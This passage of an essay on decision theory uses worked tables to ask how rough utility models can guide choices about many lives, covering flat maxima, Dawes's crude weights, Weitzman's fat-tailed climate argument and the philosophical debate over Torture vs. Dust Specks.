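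Of the three explanations, this one fits the widest range of results, including the actual decline in helping and the students' reversal between two tasks. Noisy perception probably adds to the effect, especially when people have to name a sum of money. But if people were mostly answering another question, their answers are weak evidence of the shape of their utility function for lives.

Researchers could learn more by studying people who already accept that every life counts equally and try to donate accordingly. If their answers levelled off as much as everyone else's, even when they could calculate, that would be strong evidence that something other than their stated values limits how they respond to large numbers. The reader who raised the point about breeding birds also noted that the research doesn't show how sensitive these committed altruists are to scope.

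## Why can a rough model be enough for decisions about billions of people?

The research on birds, refugee camps and diseases leaves the shape of people's utility functions uncertain, even for a few thousand lives. But a government choosing a policy for a whole population only needs to know which of the available policies is best, and it can often tell without knowing the shape.

Suppose programme A would prevent 10,000 deaths, while programme B, at the same cost, would prevent 6,000 deaths and 200,000 months of illness. The better choice depends on how many months of illness are as bad as one death. If the answer is 50, the programmes are equally good, because the 4,000 extra deaths A prevents are as bad as 200,000 months of illness. A is better whether the answer is 200 or 2,000, so a ministry can choose correctly if it knows only that the number is well above 50.

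The exact number matters only if it is close to 50, and then a mistake does little harm. If the true number is 45 and the ministry picks A, it gets about 4% less than it would from B.

For any list of options, if a model's estimate of each option's expected utility is off by at most ε, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. In the worst case, the model underrates the best option by ε and overrates the one it picks by ε.

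### How much does a small error cost?

Many decisions are about how much to do of each thing. Suppose a ministry gives a share *x* of its budget to malaria and the rest to tuberculosis, and the value of the split is

V(x) = w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − x).

Here *w* is the weight the public puts on malaria, and the logarithms mean that each extra dollar helps a programme less than the one before. The value is highest when *x* equals *w*, because that is where its slope, w/x − (1 − w)/(1 − x), is zero. A ministry that overestimates *w* by *e* will therefore overspend on malaria by *e*.

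The cost of a small error follows from a standard approximation near the best split, x*:

V(x* + e) ≈ V(x*) + V′(x*) × e + ½ × V″(x*) × e².

The slope V′ is zero at the best split, so the middle term disappears. The loss is therefore about ½ × |V″(x*)| × e², which grows with the square of the error. When *w* is 0.50, V″ is −4 and the loss is about 2e².

If the ministry estimates *w* at 0.55, it loses about 0.005. Losing 0.5% of the whole budget would do the same damage, since that would lower both logarithms by about 0.005.

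| Estimate of w (true value 0.50) | Loss in value | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.087 | 8.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.511 | 40% |

Decision theorists call this property a flat maximum, because a graph of the value is nearly level around its highest point. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, wrote that researchers had rediscovered it "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". In one of their examples, a person is paid for correctly judging which of two objects is brighter. She does best by naming the left one whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be brighter. But if every level of confidence is equally common, she could use any cutoff from 25% to 75% and lose no more than about 8% of her expected earnings. Even if she picked a new cutoff at random each time,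 she would lose at most 12%.

The flat maximum dismayed experimenters, who pay people so that they will choose carefully. If a careless choice loses them almost no money, people have little reason to take care, and their choices reveal little about what they want. This makes preferences harder to measure, but it also makes measurement errors matter less. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) takes the optimistic view that the flat maximum lets people choose whichever model is cheapest and easiest to use.

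Winterfeldt and Edwards point out that a 1% loss matters when the decision is large enough, and 1% of a billion dollars is $10 million. If the ministry's budget is $10 billion, the error of 0.05 costs it the equivalent of $50 million, so it should be willing to pay a few million for a better survey.

Such a survey can be quite accurate about a population even if it is inaccurate about each person. If the ministry wants the average weight and each person's answer contains a random error of about 0.2, the average of 1,000 answers has an error of only about 0.006, which would cost less than 0.01% of the budget. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as those caused by having to state a price.

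The loss doesn't always grow with the square of the error. If each programme's value were simply proportional to its funding, the ministry should spend everything on the one with the higher weight. If it estimated a programme's weight at 0.49 when the true weight was 0.51, it would spend the whole budget on the wrong programme. It would lose only about 4% of the value, because the two programmes are almost equally good.

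### How well do crude weights work?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence that people can often get good results with weights they have barely thought about. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared several ways of combining the same information, such as test scores and past grades, into one prediction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of his examples. The regression weights were fitted statistically, and their correlations are for new cases.

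| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the judges, as long as each variable counted in the right direction and all were on a common scale. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, and he reports that regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per variable before it beats equal weights. The patient study had 78 cases per variable and the Illinois student study had nine, which may be why regression clearly beat equal weights only for the patients.

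Dawes also discussed models fitted to a judge's own decisions. In most studies, these models predicted outcomes better than the judge did. But random weights did about as well as the judges' weights in most of these examples, so the models' success doesn't show that they had captured anything special about the judge, though one explanation had been that they captured her wisdom and removed her inconsistency.

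Some of Dawes's models were even simpler. To predict how happy a couple was, he subtracted how often they argued from how often they had sex. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Measuring this can change the answer, though, as when one woman in a later study decided to get divorced after counting.

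Predicting grades is different from deciding what to value, because the weights can eventually be checked against the actual grades. Dawes's example about values came from Denver, where the police wanted a bullet that would stop attackers better and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

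The psychologist Gary McClelland objected that difficult decisions are exactly those in which weights matter. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) points out that no admissions committee needs a model to choose an applicant with high grades and high test scores over one with neither. Once the committee has removed every applicant who is worse than another on both, the remaining applicants with better grades tend to have worse test scores. McClelland estimated that, in typical decisions with two attributes, the correlation between them among the remaining options is between −0.7 and −1. If the correlation is −0.93 and someone's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in how they would rate the options.

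The Denver bullets fit this description, with a correlation of −0.98 between stopping power and safety. Choosing the new bullet over the old one didn't require weights, because the new one was better in both respects. But Dawes notes that for eight of the bullets, no other bullet was better in both respects, and choosing among those eight did depend on the weights.

However, a low correlation can exaggerate the loss from using the wrong weights, since the person has to pick only one option, as McClelland also acknowledges. Suppose the two attributes trade off along the curve x² + y² = 1, one of the shapes he uses, and her true weights are again 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights pick the option with about 0.71 of each attribute, which is worth 0.71 to her. Her best option is worth 0.79, so she loses about 11%. That is a real loss, but much smaller than you might expect when equal weights explain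 only 12% of the variation. If her true weights were 0.55 and 0.45, she would lose only 0.5%.

### Saving two million people or perhaps six million

The saturating model has an unknown number, *K*, which sets where the value of helping more people levels off. This number can matter very little, as in a choice between two ways of fighting an epidemic. One saves 2 million people for certain. The other has a 40% chance of saving 6 million and otherwise saves nobody.

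In the linear model, the gamble is worth 0.4 × 6 million, or 2.4 million lives, so it is better than the certain option. In the saturating model, if the chooser applies the formula to the number of people she saves, the gamble is better when

0.4 × 6K / (6 + K) > 2K / (2 + K),

with *K* in millions. Dividing by *K* and multiplying out gives 4.8 + 2.4K > 12 + 2K, which is true when *K* is above 18 million.

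| K | Value of saving 2 million for certain | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.67 million | 1.50 million | Certain |
| 18 million | 1.80 million | 1.80 million | Tie |
| 100 million | 1.96 million | 2.26 million | Gamble |
| 1 billion | 2.00 million | 2.39 million | Gamble |
| 1 trillion | 2.00 million | 2.40 million | Gamble |

Someone who knows only that *K* is between 100 million and a trillion can still tell that the gamble is better. But if the probability of success is 30% instead of 40%, the certain option is better under both models. An error of ten percentage points in the probability therefore matters more here than a ten-thousandfold error in *K*.

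A small enough *K* reverses the choice. The students' minimums for medical treatments implied a *K* of at most 244,000, and at that value the certain option would be worth more than twice as much as the gamble. A ministry that treated those answers as the public's real preferences would choose the certain option, so it matters whether the students were expressing their preferences or answering an easier question.

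The chooser could also apply the saturating model to the number of people who die, as in the earlier gambles with *n* and 2*n* deaths. The gamble is then better for every *K* and any number of people at risk, because it leads to fewer deaths on average and because a model in which each further death adds less harm favours taking risks with deaths. She therefore has to decide what the model measures as well as how large *K* is.

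The threshold rises with the number of people at stake. A 40% chance of saving 6 billion people is better than saving 2 billion for certain only if *K* is above 18 billion. That is still far below a trillion, so the linear and saturating models in the earlier tables agree about this choice too.

### Can a model leave out most of the world?

The epidemic model leaves out what the survivors will do with their lives, how next year's harvest will go and who will win the next election, all of which could affect how well each option turns out.

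Taken to its extreme, expected utility theory requires a person to choose a single plan for her whole life that covers everything that might ever happen. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that he thought this was ridiculous, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead isolate a part of the world simple enough to think about, which he called a small world.

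In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that might be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. The model contains two possible states of the egg and six outcomes, such as a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, and leaves out everything else about the cook's day.

An outcome in a small world is a gamble over everything the model leaves out. For example, "a six-egg omelette" covers both a pleasant lunch and one at which somebody chokes. The model can still be sound if it assigns each outcome the expected utility of everything that might follow.

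For the epidemic, the model can leave out anything that is the same whichever option the ministry chooses, because it would add the same amount to both totals. The survivors' effects on other people do depend on the choice, since more survivors will have more effects. But if each survivor benefits others by an average of 10% of the value of a life, the linear model's totals rise from 2 million and 2.4 million to 2.2 million and 2.64 million, and the gamble is still better.

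The omission is serious if it affects one option more than the other. Suppose the gamble would use up the only stock of a drug, and the shortage would cause an average of 500,000 deaths in the next epidemic. The gamble would then be worth 1.9 million lives instead of 2.4 million, and the ministry should choose the certain option. The ministry could not have found this mistake by estimating *K* more accurately.

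Savage said he couldn't give a general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might always take judgement and experience. One guide is how much is at stake. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes computer systems that use a separate process to set how precisely they calculate, and put in more effort when the stakes are higher.

### When does a rough model fail for the whole planet?

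More effort may not help if the answer depends mostly on outcomes that nobody has observed. Economists who study climate change have to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the harm from warming, which includes a small chance of catastrophe. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this small chance could matter more than everything else in the calculation.

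His argument combines a utility function with no lower bound and a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. A common utility function in economics is U(C) = −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's. Each time consumption halves, −1/C doubles in size, so the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Limited data alone can produce a fat tail. Suppose future growth follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but economists have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. The true width might be much larger than their estimate, and a distribution that allows for this has a fat tail. Weitzman proved, in what he called the dismal theorem, that the expected value of one more unit of guaranteed future consumption is then infinite.

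A simplified example shows how the two assumptions work together. Suppose the probability that consumption halves *k* times is 1% divided by k⁴, so one halving has a probability of 1%, two about 0.06%, and three about 0.01%. In a thin-tailed version, one halving also has a probability of 1%, but each further halving is only one hundredth as likely as the one before. The total chance of any loss is just over 1% in both versions.

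The table shows what share of its consumption a society with the utility function −1/C would give up to remove the risk, if it limited how bad the worst outcome could be. Halving consumption once counts as a harm of 1.

| Limit on the worst possible harm | Share given up, fat tail | Share given up, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 million | 36% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 1% |
| No limit | Any share short of 100% | 1% |

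The limit makes no noticeable difference with the thin tail, but it determines almost the whole result with the fat tail. Yet it affects only outcomes in which consumption falls below a thousandth of today's level, which have a combined probability of about one in 260,000. Nobody would survive on so little, so the limit in effect measures how much worse human extinction is than halving everyone's consumption. Someone who can't say whether extinction is a thousand or a million times worse doesn't know whether to give up 2% or 36% of consumption.

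Weitzman also had to set a limit to get a finite answer. He based it on something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. Economists calculate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Weitzman's answer depended on the value he gave civilisation, and nobody has good data on that. He concluded that uncertainty about extreme damage could easily outweigh the effects of discounting, which had been the main dispute among climate economists until then.

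William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under restrictive assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of losing all consumption, whether from warming or an asteroid, and no society behaves this way. When Nordhaus tried extreme assumptions in his own model, catastrophe required a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage, and governments that did little to cut emissions. Since governments can learn and change course, he doubted that the theorem had much bearing on actual climate policy.

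Nordhaus's objection is convincing against an unlimited willingness to pay but less so as a defence of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an analyst who rejects the unbounded function still has to choose a limit. Weitzman (2011) argued that other mathematical versions of his argument would lead to similar conclusions. He found it "peculiar and disturbing" that the standard analysis seemed unaffected by extreme possibilities, since the result might change if economists modelled catastrophe differently.

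In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (2014), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch took the more direct approach of bounding utility. They argued that a utility function should have both a ceiling and a floor, and used such functions to study climate policy. A bounded function gives every gamble a finite expected utility, however fat the tail, but in the table the answer still ranges from 2% to 99%, depending on where the floor is.

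In the epidemic, a ministry could be wrong about *K* by a factor of ten thousand and still choose correctly. In the fat-tailed example, an error of a factor of a thousand can change how much removing the risk is worth from a minor expense to a third of all consumption. A policy that removes this risk is still worth it in every row of the table if it costs 1% of consumption. If it costs 10%, it is worth it only if the worst outcome is more than about 90,000 times as bad as halving everyone's consumption.

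## What happens to the model when 3^^^3 people are affected?

In the climate example, a limit on the worst possible harm almost entirely determined the answer, although nobody has observed an outcome anywhere near that limit. Torture vs. Dust Specks is much further from anyone's experience, and it involves no probabilities. Would you prefer that one person endure fifty years of horrible torture, or that 3^^^3 people each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye?

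When Yudkowsky posed the question in 2007, he withheld his own answer because he expected different people to find different answers obvious. Most of the first readers to reply chose the specks or declined to choose. The economist Robin Hanson then called torture the obvious answer. Yudkowsky agreed, and blamed scope insensitivity for the instinct to choose the specks. When someone later asked whether he might have got the maths wrong, he replied that he had used "a number large enough to make math unnecessary". In his view, nothing in our universe can outweigh 3^^^3 of anything noticeable, so we only need to know whether the thing being multiplied is good or bad.

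Some readers objected that a speck is too small to count, and that 3^^^3 times zero is still zero. But some people who chose the specks also said they would pay a penny to prevent all of them, so the specks must count for something. Anyone who counts a speck as zero can replace it with the mildest harm she counts as more than zero, perhaps a stubbed toe, and will face the same question.

### Two models that agree about everyone alive

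Let the torture have a harm of 1 and each speck a harm of 10^-15. If a speck lasts a second, a second of torture is about 600,000 times as bad as a speck. Let K in the saturating model be 10^13.

| People who get a speck (n) | Harm in the linear model | Harm in the saturating model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.000008000 | 0.000007994 |
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | just under 0.01 |
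| 3^^^3 | practically 3^^^3 | just under 0.01 |

For any number of people up to 8 billion, the models differ by at most 0.08%, and both make the specks far less bad than the torture. In the linear model, the specks become as bad as the torture at 10^15 people, about 125,000 times the world's population. In the saturating model they never do, because their total harm cannot exceed s × K, which is 1% of the torture's harm.

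Measuring *s* more precisely would not settle the question. If a better experiment found that *s* was 3.7 × 10^-15, 3^^^3 specks would still be worse than the torture in the linear model, by a factor too large to write out. In the saturating model, their total harm would still be only 3.7% of the torture's. The specks would be less bad than the torture in the linear model only if *s* were less than one divided by 3^^^3, and no experiment could detect a harm that small.

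But a different K can reverse the answer. If K is 10^16, the specks can reach ten times the harm of the torture, so the saturating model favours torture too. With this K, the model differs from the linear model by less than one part in a million at 8 billion people. To find out which K describes someone, a researcher would have to tell whether their answers differ from the linear model by 0.08% or 0.00008%, and people's answers are far too inconsistent for that.

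Many readers pointed out that harm need not be proportional to the number of victims, but the specks can still be worse than the torture if harm grows more slowly than that. If harm grows as the 0.32 power of the number of people, as it did when people judged the size of wars, the specks become as harmful as the torture at about 10^47 people. If each doubling of the number of people adds only one speck's worth of harm, this happens at 2^(10^15) people. That number has about 300 trillion digits, but it is still smaller than a tower of five 3s, which is itself far smaller than 3^^^3. Yudkowsky replied that for the specks to be the lesser harm, the curve would have to be flat enough to turn 3^^^3 into a small constant. In practice, this means the total harm of the specks must have a ceiling below the harm of the torture.

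### A chain of small trades

One can also argue for choosing torture without assuming any formula. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) reaches a similar conclusion about death and headaches through a series of modest comparisons. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. In the same way, enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough slightly lesser injuries are worse than those mutilations, and so on down to mild headaches. Some finite number of mild headaches must therefore be worse than a death.

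Bentham's Bulldog applied the same reasoning to dust specks in 2026. Suppose one person is in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit, which is torture. It would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees. If this pattern continues, it is worse for a vast number of people to be in slightly uncomfortable water than for one person to be in agony.

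The argument has two premises. The first, Replacement, is that things get worse if a pain becomes very slightly milder but 100,000 times as many people suffer it. The second, Transitivity, is the axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to which outcomes are worse instead of to one person's preferences.

Suppose each step makes the pain 0.1% milder. It then takes about 34,500 steps to get from the torture to a speck that is 10^-15 times as bad. If each step also multiplies the number of victims by 100,000, the final number of victims has about 173,000 digits. A tower of four 3s (3^3^3^3) has 3.6 trillion digits, and 3^^^3 is a much taller tower, so 3^^^3 people are far more than enough.

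For the argument to work, its steps must reach the speck. One version requires only that every harm have some lesser harm, enough of which would outweigh it. Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, credits the philosopher John Broome with noticing a gap in this version. The pains in such a series could have strengths of 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, which never fall below 1/2. Schönherr closes the gap with a specific list that runs from an early death through migraines on seven days a week, then six, then five, to one barely noticeable headache that lasts a minute.

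### Which trade could someone refuse?

If someone prefers the specks and her preferences are transitive, she must refuse at least one of the trades. To find which one the saturating model refuses, let the harm of a pain of strength *x* to *n* people be x × n × K / (n + K), with K still at 10^13.

The first four steps raise the number of victims from one to 10^20, and each makes things worse. The fifth raises it to 10^25, but 10^20 victims already bring the total within one part in ten million of its ceiling. The extra victims therefore add almost nothing, and the 0.1% reduction in pain outweighs them. Someone with this utility function would rather have 10^25 people tortured than have 10^20 people tortured 0.1% more severely.

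That is a serious drawback, and other ways to break the chain have similar ones. Someone might hold that one death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. Norcross replies that this person would then have to prefer the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe to a single death.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposed a different break, arguing that any harm that interferes with a person's major life projects is worse than any number of harms that don't. In Schönherr's counterexample, Bob wants to be a trombonist. Ann must either give Bob headaches that force him to take up the flute, his second choice, or give everyone headaches almost bad enough to interfere with their own major projects. On Dorsey's view she should spare Bob, but it seems much better to give Bob the headaches.

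Bentham's Bulldog tries to make a refusal harder by varying how long the pain lasts. Suppose someone thinks that a certain ten-minute pain is worse than any number of slightly milder pains. Shortening the pain by a second but giving it to 100,000 times as many people seems worse. After 599 of these steps, a huge number of people have one second of pain each. Giving each of them ten minutes of a slightly milder pain instead also seems worse. To keep her view, she must deny that one of these steps makes things worse, although each seems to.

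One reader of the post answered that nature is full of thresholds. For example, a single gamma ray can knock an electron loose, but a trillion radio waves can't. The reader argued that agony also differs in kind from the discomfort of a speck, because torture and a speck activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits.

Agony may well differ in kind from mild discomfort. But if that difference is why the chain of comparisons fails, there must be two almost identical pains such that one person suffering the stronger is worse than any number of people suffering the weaker. The facts about nerves don't imply this, because they describe what happens in one nervous system, not how to compare harms across many people.

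Bentham's Bulldog also objects to any model in which later specks count for less, because a speck in one person's eye shouldn't matter less when people in distant galaxies have specks too. For example, if the first speck has a harm of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, even infinitely many specks have a total harm of only 2. In the saturating model with 10^15 people and a K of 10^13, one more speck adds only about a ten-thousandth as much harm as the first. A defender can reply that the model describes how much a chooser cares, not how much each victim's eye hurts, but she would still have to accept caring less about one victim merely because there are others.

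### Can "worse than" run in a circle?

Someone could instead accept every trade and still prefer the specks if she gives up transitivity. Larry Temkin, building on an example by Stuart Rachels, argues that a series of changes for the worse can add up to a change for the better. The number of people suffering may decide which outcome is worse when two pains are almost equally strong, but the strength of the pains may decide it when they differ as much as a speck and torture do. Because the comparisons depend on different factors, they need not form a consistent ranking.

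Norcross uses a runaway trolley to show the problem with circular rankings. The driver has three reasonable options: killing one person, breaking a million people's legs, or giving ten billion people a mild headache. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death, then whatever the driver picks, another option is better.

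A trader could also exploit such preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She would then have what she started with and be three cents poorer. She could avoid this by considering her earlier or later swaps and refusing some, but Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to believe that the value of a swap should depend on how she got what she has.

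Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer makes circular preferences seem more natural. A man wears a device that delivers electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000, and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one setting. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always takes the money. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0. Norcross replies that some of the steps must harm the man, even if he can't tell which, because he is screaming by 1,000 and wasn't at 0.

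No utility function can represent circular preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. If Temkin is right, the mistake in modelling this choice is using a utility function at all, whatever its shape. Giving up transitivity may not remove the strangeness either. According to Bentham's Bulldog, Theron Pummer has argued that there would still be some level of pain that is worse than the torture if enough people suffer it, and a barely milder level that is not worse however many people suffer it.

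### Do harms to different people add up?

Both models give a total for many people's harms, and some philosophers reject such totals. One reader objected to Bentham's Bulldog that specks in a trillion different eyes are a trillion separate events, so nobody experiences anything worse than a speck.

The philosopher John Taurek defended a strict version of this view. According to Munoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Taurek held that headaches for five people are no worse than a headache for a sixth. Munoz discusses the objection that this view conflicts with transitivity. Suppose Fred's headache is exactly as bad as headaches for five strangers, and also exactly as bad as headaches for four of them. By transitivity, the five headaches are then exactly as bad as the four. But the five are the same four plus one more, which seems clearly worse.

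Taurek's view would also make most public decisions impossible to model. If a ministry could save either two million people or six million others, the difference in numbers would not be a reason to save the six million.

T. M. Scanlon compared people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In his example, Jones is trapped under fallen equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match. No viewer's complaint about missing part of the match is nearly as strong as Jones's, so the station should free him however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, nobody with a speck in their eye has as strong a complaint as the person facing torture.

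Scanlon's theory has difficulty when a rescuer can save either one life or five, because each person has an equally strong complaint. Zhang (2024) argues in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon's solution fails, and proposes a test that counts people in some conflicts but not in others. Under this test, a rescuer should save more lives rather than fewer, but headaches do not outweigh a life.

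Alex Voorhoeve drew such a line by asking what people may do for themselves. A person may not let a stranger die to cure her own headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a life. But she might be permitted to save her own arm instead of a stranger's life, so enough arms could outweigh a life. Schönherr objects that someone who allocates medicine has no arm of her own at stake, so what people may do out of concern for themselves doesn't settle what she should do.

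The chain is also a problem for partial counting. On such a view, enough lost arms might outweigh a life, and enough lost fingers might outweigh those arms, but no number of lost fingers counts against a life. This violates transitivity. Liao and Lim report that Patrick Tomlin and Norcross have objected that such views also break two other rules. Separability requires that people who fare the same under two options make no difference to the choice between them. Contraction consistency requires that someone who would pick A from a list still pick A when one of the other options is removed.

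Some arguments for choosing torture start from what each individual would choose for herself. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) argues that most people already accept two judgements. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. The second is that it is better for those five million people to face that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. Together, these imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

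Readers made a similar argument about specks. Most people would blink to keep a speck out of their eye, even though closing their eyes for a moment probably raises their chance of being kidnapped and tortured by more than one in 3^^^3. So each of the 3^^^3 people should prefer a one in 3^^^3 chance of torture to the certainty of a speck. If all of them took that chance, the expected number tortured would be one.

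In *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a 2011 discussion, a reader accepted this reasoning for one person but not for a group. The reader argued that John may rationally risk torture to avoid a speck in his own eye, but that this doesn't make a speck in Alice's eye comparable to torture for Bob. This view is consistent, but it implies that a choice can be wrong even if everyone would have wanted it beforehand.

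Michael Huemer's argument, which Bentham's Bulldog repeats, combines risks across galaxies. Suppose that in each of N galaxies we can either spare everyone on a planet a stubbed toe or take a one-in-N chance of preventing one torture. If N is vast, sparing the toes seems better in each galaxy. If distant events don't affect the comparison, sparing the toes in all the galaxies must also be better. But taking every chance would prevent one torture on average, with a probability of about 63% of preventing at least one. Someone with a bounded function can reject the step from each galaxy to all of them, because in her function the value of sparing toes in one galaxy depends on how many toes she spares elsewhere.

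Another reader in the 2011 discussion argued for choosing torture over the specks without adding up harms. The reader assumed that people are already in different amounts of pain. In this small version, a speck adds one unit of pain and torture adds three.

| Person | Pain before | After specks for everyone but Alice | After torture for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
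| Carol | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With either the torture or the specks, one person ends up at each level of suffering from 0 to 3. Someone who doesn't care who suffers should therefore be indifferent between the two. If a fifth person also gets a speck, the specks become the worse option. The same argument holds if torture is a trillion units, as long as there is someone at every level below it.

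This argument also applies to bounded utility functions, provided they depend only on how many people end up at each level of pain. The saturating model avoids it by counting specks without considering the pain people already have. The argument is weakest in assuming that a speck still makes Dan worse off when he is already close to torture. Another reader replied that if everyone started with no pain, he would rather give each person one unit of pain than give anyone a trillion. The original puzzle doesn't specify how much pain people start with, but 3^^^3 people as varied as those alive today would surely include someone at every level.

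### Are there 3^^^3 different people to harm?

Another objection is that there can't be 3^^^3 different people. One reader estimated that at most 10^(10^20) distinct human-like minds are possible. That is far fewer than 3^^^3, so almost all of the people would be exact duplicates of others, with the same thoughts and feelings from birth to death. If specks in duplicates' eyes add no further harm, the total harm has an upper limit.

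But a bounded utility function can still favour the torture if its ceiling is this high. In the linear model, specks for 10^15 different people are already as bad as the torture, and the ceiling of 10^(10^20) is vastly higher than that.

It is also unclear whether duplicates should count for nothing. The reader who proposed the limit pointed out that a simulated mind could run on a computer with spare circuits that repeat every calculation. If each copy counted, the mind's pain would matter more just because the computer had more parts. But some theories in cosmology imply an infinite universe in which every possible brain state occurs somewhere. If duplicates counted for nothing in such a universe, hurting someone would add no harm because an exact duplicate of the victim would be suffering elsewhere anyway, and few people accept that conclusion.

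Another suggestion was to weight every conscious experience so that the weights add up to 1. The total harm of the specks could then never exceed 10^-15, the harm of a single speck at full weight. The torture would be worse if its victim had a weight above 10^-15. But if all 3^^^3 people had equal weights, the victim's weight would be about one in 3^^^3, and the specks would be worse again.

### Is this a fair test of anyone's values?

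The philosophers John Broome and Michael Huemer distrust intuitions about very large numbers. Nobody can picture ten billion people, let alone 3^^^3, so the feeling that the specks are less bad than torture may be a response to "a lot of people" rather than to the actual number. One reader noticed that he had intuitively treated 3^^^3 as about twenty, and twenty specks are obviously better than torture in both models.

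Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should also trust principles more than judgements about single cases. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, even a true principle will seem wrong in about 10% of cases. One apparent counterexample is therefore weak evidence against Replacement or Transitivity.

But distrust of intuitions about large numbers also weakens the chain. The chain has 34,500 steps and already involves 10^100 people by the twentieth, so nearly every trade is between numbers nobody can picture. The reason to accept those trades is that they follow the same rule as trades with familiar numbers, but the saturating model also follows that rule for the first four steps. Ignoring all intuitions about large numbers would remove the main reason to prefer the specks without giving us a reason to extend the rule.

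A more cautious view is that people have no preference at this scale. A reader in the 2011 discussion wrote that his moral judgement "does not accept 3^^^3 dust specs as an input". His preferences are incomplete in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so no single utility function represents them at that scale. Another reader accepted a function accurate to a few significant figures for a few billion people, and saw no reason it should also work for 3^^^3. He took a recommendation of torture over a blink as a sign that the model had failed.

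Yudkowsky thought it disreputable to leave the question open. He argued that doing nothing is also a choice, and that an input that crashes a program reveals a flaw even if no user would ever enter it. He is right that someone who really believes every victim counts equally, without exception, has no grounds for stopping at 3^^^3. But someone who states the principle may have meant only the numbers of people that choices actually affect, and may learn from the puzzle that she had never decided about larger numbers. Newton's laws, similarly, are extremely accurate for cars and fail near the speed of light. Physicists could discover this by experiment, but no experiment can put 3^^^3 people at stake.

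Some readers tried to make the number easier to grasp by repeating the choice. If someone chose specks 10^17 times in fifty years, each of the 3^^^3 people would get about 63 million specks a second and go blind. Choosing torture every time would harm only 10^17 people. Yudkowsky argued that an action that is bad when repeated is usually bad the first time too, unless repetition changes something special. Here it does, because a million specks in one eye do much more damage than one speck in each of a million eyes. Someone can therefore refuse to blind people and still choose the specks once.

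A fairer test would use numbers that people can check against real decisions, as Norcross does with motorway speed limits. A higher limit saves many drivers a little time but causes a few more deaths, and most of us still think the limit is sometimes worth raising. Anyone who agrees has accepted that enough small inconveniences can outweigh a death. The comparison with torture isn't exact, because drivers share both the risk and the benefit, while the torture victim gains nothing. The speed limit also affects only millions of people, so someone could accept a higher one under either the linear model or a saturating one.

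## Does a bounded utility function solve Pascal's mugging?

Torture vs. Dust Specks fixes the number of victims and involves no probabilities. In Pascal's mugging, the stranger picks the number, and the person he threatens has to weigh it against the chance that he is telling the truth.

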